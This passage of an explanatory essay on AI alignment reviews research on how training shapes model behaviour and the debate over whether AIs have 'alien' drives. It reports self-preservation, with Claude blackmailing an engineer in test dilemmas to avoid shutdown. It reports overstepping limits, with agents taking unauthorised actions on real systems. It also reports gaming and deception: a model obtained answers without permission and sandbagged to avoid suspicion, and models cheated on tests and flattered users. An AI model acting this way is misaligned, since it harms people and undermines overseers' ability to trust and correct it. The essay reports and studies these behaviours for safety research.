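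It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many different environments, such as seeking reward. As a rough illustration, suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one of them is reinforced in 1% of the training, but the habit of working out what the grader wants may be reinforced in all of it. With only two kinds of task, the narrow habit would be reinforced in half of the training. So variety may remove habits like running right while encouraging the model to please the grader.

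Training can also strengthen traits that don't affect the reward. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* gives the example of a model that can complete a programming task either happily or in distress and gets the same reward both ways. Whichever it tends to do at the start may become more common, because each success reinforces everything that went with it. How the model behaved before this training is therefore a better guide to the outcome than the principle of indifference, which would give the two ways equal probability.

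A language model gets that starting point mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text that people wrote. That text is therefore very important.

### When good behaviour carries over

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being switched off. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behavior in Claude and tried to remove it.

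They concluded that the company's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, and so hadn't taught the model how to behave when acting on its own. In the dilemmas, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

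A very different set of examples worked just as well with about 1/28 of that data. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Although the assistant faced no dilemma itself and took no action, training on its advice changed how the model acted when it was tempted. The model also did better on a broader test of its behaviour than the models trained directly on dilemmas.

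In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably erodes good behaviour.

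Two other projects support the same conclusion. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned both identically, and the models ended up with different values. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers.

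So developers have some control over what training produces. If good behaviour were one target among billions and training picked at random, a few million words of advice reducing blackmail would be very surprising. But a rate of 19% would be terrible for a system in wide use, and even 1% is high if the system faces many such choices. The experiments also measured behaviour in tests, where a model might do well only because it seeks to please its grader, as Højmark and colleagues point out.

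Kutasov and colleagues also found failures. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas nearly eliminated blackmail, but in situations far from that training the model still misbehaved much more often than some later models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a gloomier general assessment. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some kinds of training may carry over much better than others, and researchers are still finding out which.

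In 2026, AI agents also took unauthorised actions on real computer systems outside their tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### The dispute over "alien" drives

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports its claim about AI preferences with parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

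The book's online supplement lists some evidence that AIs have "alien" drives, including Claude's blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery by ChatGPT, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler himself was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in AI systems.

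They seem to be right that these cases don't show alien drives. Emergent misalignment and the effect of stories about good AIs both suggest that a language model's character draws heavily on human writing. But an AI that acts for human reasons can still do harm, such as blackmailing someone. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a person who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, because their preferences would differ from other people's.

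The two sides also disagree about what friendly behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say it shows little, because developers trained the models repeatedly until they behaved that way. They make a counting argument that many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely, and that most of those goals would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. This could be a plot to poison everyone, and one could argue that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody would believe in a plot without specific evidence.

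The reply works well against the counting argument. But we trust the colleague because we know a lot about people, including that they rarely poison cookies. We know much less about AI systems, so we can't just assume they deserve the same trust.

Suppose friendly behaviour is 95% likely if training produces friendly goals, and 90% likely if it produces other goals along with a habit of acting friendly. Seeing friendly behaviour raises the odds of friendly goals by a factor of only 1.06. If friendly behaviour were just 10% likely given other goals, the factor would be 9.5. Barnett and colleagues think the book's theory most naturally implies that we should often have caught AIs plotting against us by now, which would make friendly behaviour strong evidence of friendly goals. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the theory implies that we should have caught AIs doing this.

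If they are right about this, their theory makes no definite prediction about present systems, so good behaviour by these models is little evidence against it, but present systems can't give it much support either. In defence of the supplement's list, bad behaviour that appears despite training against it is more informative than good behaviour that training rewarded. But the list would be stronger evidence if they had predicted which kinds of bad behaviour would appear and how often.

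Their argument also relies on comparing training to evolution. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely think so too. This is a good reason to expect training to shape behaviour more closely than evolution did. It doesn't show that training shapes behaviour closely enough, because gradient descent also adjusted every number in the agent that ran right.

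### From present systems to stronger ones

Evan Hubinger, whose defence of counting programs came up in the dispute about memorisation, thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he wrote that he would find it hard to choose between the ideals of one Claude model and those of a typical person, and would probably pick Claude's. He is still very worried about future systems. These views are consistent because present systems differ from much more capable ones in ways that affect what evidence from the present systems shows about later ones.

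One difference is how strongly a system can optimize its objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, optimizing an incomplete objective improved results at first, then made them worse once the robot took it too far. We would expect years of good results from weak systems if their objectives were complete, but we might also see them if the objectives were incomplete and the systems had not yet optimized them far enough to do serious harm.

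Another question is whether people would notice a fault. Højmark and colleagues describe a version of Claude Mythos that got hold of a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic found out and reported it, which fits Garfinkel's expectation that failed attempts at deception would come before successful ones. But the model had written its reasoning down, and Lindsey reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers now put more effort into examining what happens inside the network.

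Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive difference is that people get no second attempt once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line at that point. They give the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in this middle range while people find and fix problems, and they point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through such fixes.

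A commenter on the essay objected that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers produce it artificially in weaker systems, people dismiss the result as a toy example. This is a fair complaint about some critics, but it doesn't show how likely the behaviour is, and we can't estimate that just from the fact that the behaviour hasn't appeared.

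Trends are more useful here than single results. In the o3 experiment, one unwanted trait grew as training continued, while Chen and colleagues found that their repairs still worked on somewhat larger models. Neither trend was measured in systems anywhere near capable of overpowering humanity, and extending them that far would be a guess. But researchers can keep measuring both as systems improve, which would give them some warning if unwanted traits began to outpace the repairs.
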